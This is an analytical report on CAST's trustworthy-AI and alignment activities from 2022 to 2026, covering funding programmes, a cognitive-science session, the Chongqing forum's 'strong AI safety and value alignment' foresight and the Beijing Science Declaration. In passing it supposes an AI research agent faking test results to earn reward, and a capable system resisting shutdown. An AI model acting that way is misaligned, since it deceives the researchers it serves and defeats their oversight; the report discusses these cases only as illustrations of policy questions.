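CAST published its 2022 item on trustworthy AI on 27 June. In August, the Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部) invited applications for a national AI programme. The ministry's application guide, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南* (2022), set out 16 research tasks with a planned budget of 472 million yuan. One task was a study of legislation for trustworthy AI, so CAST's item may at first seem to have succeeded.

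The order of events does not suggest that CAST's list led to this. A draft, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南建议* (2022), had appeared in May and already described making AI "safe and trustworthy" as one of the obstacles researchers had to overcome. Another national programme was funding related work which, according to *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南*, aimed to open up the "black box" of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. The societies, the ministry and the research funders were probably responding to the same scientific debate, and some of the same people may have advised more than one of them.

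None of the AI items can be linked to later funding or policy. CAST promised follow-up in 2022, 2023 and 2025, but its announcements did not mention grants. In 2023 it reported that some societies were holding meetings and arranging joint research on the published problems, but did not say which ones. Chen Jian, the food scientist on the 2025 panel, thought that solving the problems would require scientists, governments and companies to reach agreement in turn. That would make the list a starting point for seeking support.

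The list may still affect what researchers pay attention to. Wang Xiaoyun said she had nominated AI security because she wanted more AI experts and cryptographers to notice the field and work together. The listing and the newspaper interviews that came with it probably helped, though the effect would have been hard to measure.

### The session of 21 July 2026

Six days after CAST released the 2026 list, about a hundred researchers met at the China Science and Technology Hall in Beijing for a session on the foundations of AI in mathematics, cognition and neuroscience. CAST hosted the session, and the Chinese Psychological Society, the national cognitive science society and its counterpart in Guangdong province organised it. 李 (2026) summarised twelve talks in *中国科协年会“人工智能基础（数理/认知/神经科学等）”专题论坛举办*.

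Luo Yuejia, president of the Chinese Psychological Society, argued that psychology could help AI understand thought, emotion and social life, and that AI gave psychologists a "digital laboratory". Wang Yizhou of Peking University wanted AI to move from recognising things to acting in the world and learning about cause and effect. Kuai Shuguang of East China Normal University described how to turn the rules of human social interaction into models that AI agents can run and researchers can test. Several other talks covered brain-computer interfaces, mental illness or digital copies of the brain.

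Liu Chao of Beijing Normal University spoke about how to give AI a stable disposition to do good (*xiangshan*). This is a question about value alignment, a term Li used when summing up the session. Stability matters because an AI system might behave well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. The report covered the talk in only one sentence and did not explain how Liu would produce such a disposition, how anyone would test for it or who would decide what counts as good.

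The round table's four announced subjects were the mechanisms of intelligence, brain-computer interaction, medical uses, and ethics and governance. Jiang Yi, director of the Institute of Psychology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, chaired the first part, on how intelligence arises and how to turn theories about it into testable models. Li Baoming of Hangzhou Normal University chaired the second, where participants discussed how reliable models are, how much individuals differ and where the limits of AI's use should lie. Those limits are an ethical matter, especially in medicine, but the report recorded no proposals for rules.

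All twelve speakers came from universities, and most study the mind or the brain. That may be why alignment came up as a question about how a machine could acquire values, and why little was reported about what a company or regulator should do if a machine failed to acquire them.

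## CAST's international forums and the Beijing science declaration, 2019 to 2026

CAST launched the World Science and Technology Development Forum (WSTDF), an international forum, in 2019. The forum met in Chongqing from 21 to 23 October 2026 and published a list of research problems that included alignment, which was missing from a different list CAST had published three months earlier. That same week, CAST helped the International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, hold a meeting in Beijing. The public part of that meeting ended with a declaration that included a passage on AI. Wang Guangqian, who had become CAST's chair in July, spoke at both meetings.

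### The Chongqing forum

The WSTDF had met seven times before it came to Chongqing. CAST set it up for scientists, educators and business people from China and abroad, with sustainable development rather than AI as its broad subject. Reports of the 2026 meeting describe the earlier ones only in general terms, so it is unclear from them whether AI ethics or alignment had come up before.

CAST and the Chongqing government hosted the 2026 forum, whose theme was a new ecosystem for future industries. About 800 guests attended, according to Guangming Online's *2026年世界科技与发展论坛在重庆开幕* (2026). At a September briefing, the organisers had reported more than 160 foreign guests from nearly 40 countries and regions.

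The most senior UN speaker was Li Junhua, the under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, who appeared by video. He said his department would work more closely with CAST on open science and spreading technology. Tan Seng Chuan, president of WFEO, the engineering federation that had supported the congress in Tianjin, talked about helping engineers work across borders and improving engineering in developing countries. The head of Myanmar's engineering council mentioned the far-reaching effects of AI and hoped the forum would help narrow the technology gap. Chongqing Daily's *2026年世界科技与发展论坛在渝开幕* (2026) summarised all three speeches without mentioning AI safety.

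Wang proposed cooperating with other countries on opening up new industries, on green development, and on raising the governance of science and technology to a new level, guided by the idea that technology should be a force for good. In the summary, he neither applies this last proposal to AI nor suggests a rule. Two days earlier in Beijing, he had more specifically called for responsible AI and better rules on research ethics. The difference probably reflects the two programmes more than any change of mind, since responsible AI was an official theme in Beijing and Chongqing's theme was industry.

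### "Strong AI safety and value alignment"

At the opening, CAST released its ten "foresights" for 2026, which cover five fields, apparently with two in each. The two on digital technology are autonomous research agents for original scientific discovery and "strong AI safety and value alignment". The others include two-way brain-computer interfaces, gene editing inside the body, atomic-scale manufacturing, fusion reactors and space mining.

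The English phrase is ambiguous, but the Chinese makes it clearer that "strong" describes the AI, so the item is about making strong AI safe and aligning its values. Philosophers use "strong AI" for a machine that has a mind. In writing about technology, the term more often means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, which English speakers usually call artificial general intelligence. The second meaning fits better here, because a very capable system could be dangerous whether or not it has a mind. Reports of the launch did not include a definition, though, and the title does not specify how capable a system must be to count.

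Safety and alignment overlap but are not the same. Suppose a laboratory asks an AI agent to find a better battery material. If the agent learns to fake test results because its training rewarded impressive numbers, it is misaligned, because it is pursuing something the laboratory did not want. If a thief copies the agent and has it design an explosive, the agent may be doing exactly what its user asks, and alignment with that user would make matters worse. Since *anquan* can also mean security, the item could include both cases.

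It is broader than the reliability and security items in CAST's earlier problem lists because it also covers the goals of AI systems.

Xinhua's *新能源、新智造* (2026) gives a short account of how CAST chose the ten items:

1. Large AI models simulated several possible futures. They also reasoned backwards, which presumably meant starting from a future result and working out what would have to happen first.
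2. Alongside this, the organisers looked for technical trends in research papers and patents.
3. They checked the two sets of results against each other.
4. Experts from several fields reviewed what was left and settled the final list.

The account does not name the models or reviewers or give the number of candidates, so we can't tell whether an AI model first suggested alignment or a reviewer insisted on it. CAST's problem lists are easier to trace because CAST has at least published how many proposals it received and how many experts voted.

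Qiao Jie, a vice-chair of CAST and a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said the list was meant to identify "non-consensus" directions with great disruptive potential that had not yet entered the mainstream. She hoped it would be a reference for research planning, industry and technology governance.

Her description does not fit the list well. Fusion was already on CAST's July list of problems, and governments and companies have spent heavily on gene editing and brain-computer interfaces. Alignment was not obscure either. A speaker had discussed it at CAST's own annual conference in July, and an initiative drafted under CAST's direction in April had included a warning about loss of control. Searching papers and patents is also an odd way to find neglected ideas, since it tends to turn up subjects many people already work on. The simulations may have corrected for this, but nobody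 has published enough about them to check.

Qiao may have meant only that experts still disagree about how to solve these problems. That is true of alignment and would be a good reason to list it. But if CAST's leaders regard alignment as outside the mainstream, the item is a suggestion for further study and not a sign that they have made it a priority.

Searches found no text from CAST explaining the item. The closest thing to an explanation is in Xinhua's *As AI moves deeper into scientific research, experts weigh its promise, limits* (2026), published two weeks after the forum. It says the forum "highlighted AI safety", reflecting a growing interest in making AI's part in research "reliable and controllable". This is narrower than the item's title suggests. It would cover a research agent that invents data, for example, but not necessarily a very capable system that resists being switched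 off. It is also a reporter's interpretation, and CAST may have meant something broader.

The same article quotes Nils Christian Stenseth, a professor at the University of Oslo, as saying that disease specialists, ecologists and epidemiologists need to work out together which models and parameters are right, rather than leave this entirely to AI. Mo Fanyang of Peking University, also discussing how to use today's tools carefully, wanted scientists to keep setting the questions and to establish procedures for human review and risk management.

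### What the forum discussed and produced

If CAST had wanted to make AI safety a main subject, it had twelve parallel forums to work with. Their subjects were:

- intelligent sensing, simulation, embodied AI and intelligent manufacturing
- industrial design, smart materials and the training of engineers
- green hydrogen, carbon capture and new energy vehicles
- biosafety, together with the health of people, animals and the environment
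- deep space exploration

AI safety was not among the twelve named subjects. One of the forum's four general topics was "global challenges and collaborative governance", but only biosafety and perhaps space seem to belong under it.

How the organisers put the programme together partly explains this. International scientific organisations based in China ran the parallel forums with Chinese learned societies, and each chose its own field, with a robotics organisation taking embodied AI and a hydrogen association taking hydrogen. The organisers also matched three featured forums to Chongqing's plans for future industries, as Chongqing Daily's *2026年世界科技与发展论坛将于十月在渝举行* (2026) reported from the September briefing. None of the organisations named was concerned with AI safety, and the city had no obvious industrial reason to ask for one that was.

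Safety could still come up in sessions on other subjects. For *AI offers new opportunities for industrial applications*, Mi (2026) interviewed several participants for the news site China.org.cn. Mohammad Obaidat, a simulation expert at the University of Jordan, said that AI could now write much of the code for simulators, but that a plausible simulation could still get the physics wrong. He thought human supervision and checking were essential, especially where mistakes would be dangerous. Luo Yuanxin, an engineering professor at Chongqing University, warned against treating AI's answers as established conclusions. These are sensible points about reliability that an engineer could act on at once, but they do not address how to give a system the right goals.

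The forum's more concrete outcomes were about engineering and local development. CAST and WFEO signed a memorandum of understanding. Reports did not include its terms, but Tan's speech suggests it concerns engineers' mobility and skills. The forum also released two international standards. One is a template for describing uses of intelligent manufacturing, and the other covers how different manufacturing platforms work together in simulations. Judging by their titles, neither is about AI safety.

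The most detailed work was on Chongqing itself. Twelve members of the national academies led more than a hundred experts in seven research groups, which spent four months visiting over 50 organisations. They gave the city 56 recommendations on its development, according to Chongqing Daily's *2026年世界科技与发展论坛在渝闭幕* (2026). Participants also signed eight projects, including an aerospace design centre, and set up four joint platforms, one of them for turning brain research into treatments. The closing report mentions no comparable research group or project on alignment. The next forum will be in Shaanxi province in 2027, and a session on alignment there would be a better sign of lasting interest than another place on the list.

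### The International Science Council in Beijing

The International Science Council, formed in 2018 by the merger of separate councils for the natural and the social sciences, hosted the Beijing meeting. CAST, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the Beijing government organized it jointly. At the council's 2025 general assembly in Oman, CAST had won the right to hold the meeting, according to Xinhua's *国际科学理事会中期会员大会聚焦以科技应对全球挑战* (2026), so its role was larger than being one of four partners suggests.

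In English the event was called the "2026 International Science Council (ISC) Midterm Members' Meeting and Beijing Science Dialogue". More than a thousand people from 88 countries and regions attended. The public dialogue ran from 19 to 21 October, and the council's members met on 22 and 23 October. The dialogue's three themes were science as a global public good, responsible AI for global challenges, and trust between science and society. The first is close to the council's long-standing motto.

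CAST also saw the meeting as a way to gain influence. In May, the Chinese committee that deals with the council met to review the preparations, and a member of CAST's Party group addressed it. CAST's *2026 Plenary Meeting of the China National Committee* (2026) reports that participants stressed taking the "strategic initiative" in improving global science governance and preparing more Chinese experts to serve in international organisations. Gong Ke, who had chaired sessions in Tianjin, attended as one of the committee's vice-presidents. These aims help explain why CAST would put so much work into another organisation's meeting. They do not make it a Chinese government event, since scientific bodies in other countries also want their people in international posts.

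At the opening on 19 October, Wang said that scientists should use technology for good, develop responsible AI, improve research ethics and the rules governing research, and narrow the digital divide. He also called for sharing scientific data and facilities worldwide. Yin Yong, Beijing's mayor, promised that the city would help build a system for governing AI and other new technologies, according to Guangming Online's *国际科学理事会中期会员大会首次落地北京* (2026). Neither gave details of what such rules would require.

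The foreign speakers were more worried about politics than about AI. The council's president, Peter Gluckman, regretted that enthusiasm for agreements such as the Paris climate accord had faded. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics, said that humanity's greatest difficulty was now whether people could work together, rather than technology itself. He thought most academic cooperation outside military fields still had plenty of room to grow, according to *以科学为舟赴美好未来* (代, 2026). On 21 October Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, met the foreign guests and told them China was ready to work with all sides.

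### Who wrote and adopted the declaration

The declaration's Chinese title, *Beijing kexue xuanyan*, means "Beijing Science Declaration", but its official English title is uncertain. Eleven months before the meeting, the council called it the "Beijing Declaration" in its plan and scheduled it for the closing ceremony (International Science Council, 2025). The organisers had thus planned a declaration long before most participants saw a draft, as is common at large conferences.

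Zhu Yongguan, a vice-president of the council and president of its Chinese committee, introduced the text at the opening. The organisers had asked for comments on a draft. Zuo Fang, who runs the office of an international marine research project at East China Normal University, took part in this consultation and described the result in *《北京科学宣言》——新的开始，新的长征* (左, 2026). Reports credit the text to discussions among scientists, heads of scientific organisations, policymakers and others from around the world, but do not name the people who drafted it.

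Both sides probably contributed to the declaration, judging by its wording. It promises to build a "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi Jinping's best-known foreign policy phrases, and to support freedom and responsibility in science, which the council has made central to its own principles. The wording does not show how much of the text CAST wrote.

A speaker read the declaration at the closing of the dialogue on the evening of 21 October, in the name of "we, scientists from around the world", along with leaders of scientific organisations, government representatives, youth networks and others. Beijing Youth Daily's *中外科学界代表发布《北京科学宣言》* (2026) described the reading and did not mention a vote or signatures. The council's members did not begin their own meeting until the next day. On the public evidence, the text is a statement issued on behalf of the participants, not a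 resolution that the council's members adopted. The members may have approved it beforehand by another route, and the council's officers clearly supported it. The organisers planned to send it to the United Nations through the council, which gives it a better chance of being read there than most conference declarations.

### What it asks for on AI

The declaration contains 18 commitments under four headings, one of which is responsible AI. It recognises that AI offers research great opportunities but also threatens research integrity, the reliability of knowledge, public trust and the environment. It adds that global discussions of AI have largely overlooked its effects on researchers and on knowledge as a public good. That complaint explains the passage's focus. China News Service's *《北京科学宣言》发布* (2026) gives the fullest account of the five measures that follow:

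1. Develop shared norms for using AI in research, adapted to each discipline. These should set limits on its use, keep results reproducible and traceable, and make sure that contributors get credit.
2. Use AI in research for human wellbeing and the public interest, without creating new digital divides.
3. Agree on common rules, ethical principles and models of governance that make AI safe, fair, transparent, explainable and accountable, and that prevent misuse.
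4. Base AI governance on scientific evidence and involve social scientists from the start.
5. Expand international cooperation through training, exchanges and shared knowledge.

The appeal is addressed to the wider international community, and the reported measures set no deadlines and assign no tasks to particular institutions. Journals, universities and learned societies could write the norms in the first measure without waiting for a government. For example, a journal might require authors to state which parts of an analysis an AI agent carried out and to keep the records needed to repeat it. CAST is well placed to help because it supervises learned societies and already promotes research ethics. The third measure is harder to carry out because common rules for AI would need the agreement of governments and companies, which did not issue the text.

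The third measure lists safety as one of several qualities that AI should have. The reported passage does not mention value alignment or loss of control. The declaration and the Chongqing foresights came out on the same day, but the declaration dealt mostly with how scientists use AI, while the foresight was about AI that might become as capable as scientists.

According to Zuo, some scientists at the forum asked whether they could fully understand what happens inside neural networks and language models that perform better than expected. Zuo called this uncertainty a central problem that needed an urgent response. It bears directly on alignment, because it is difficult to confirm that a system has the right goals if nobody can see how it reaches its decisions. But the account of the discussion is Zuo's impression, and the only related request in the five measures is for AI to be explainable.

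Qi Peixiao, a researcher at CAST's institute for science popularisation, argued in *《北京科学宣言》的启示* (齐, 2026) that people who explain AI to the public should cover why it makes mistakes, who is responsible for them and how to recognise machine-made information, as well as what the technology can do. CAST could start on this straight away, as public education is one of its main jobs.

### Shanghai and the United Nations

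China's main international meeting on AI governance is the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which began in 2018 and added global governance to its agenda in 2024. CAST has been one of its hosts, including in 2023 and 2024, when the official host lists also included several ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai government. In 2021, the presidents of many national learned societies met there to discuss AI and cities. The office of the conference's organising committee hosted that session and Tongji University organised it, according to *Tongji University organizes the AI Forum of Academic Association Presidents* (Huang, 2021). Huang does not mention CAST in connection with the session.

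The 2026 conference shows how much more a government can do at such an event. At the opening, Xi Jinping called for human wisdom and international consensus to guide AI, according to Chen and Gu's *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026). The day before, on 16 July, governments signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The state planning agency and other departments then released a plan for international cooperation on AI that included safety governance, and the industry ministry guided the release of another on AI ethics. China also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Youth Daily's *2026世界人工智能大会开幕 系列成果发布* (2026). The conference also issued a chair's statement, which Beijing Review printed in full. None of these reports describes a role for CAST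 in the results.

It is unclear how much of CAST's work with the United Nations involves AI, or whether CAST has ever run a session on AI at a UN meeting. Li Junhua's offer in Chongqing suggests a working relationship with his UN department, but he was talking about open science and spreading technology.
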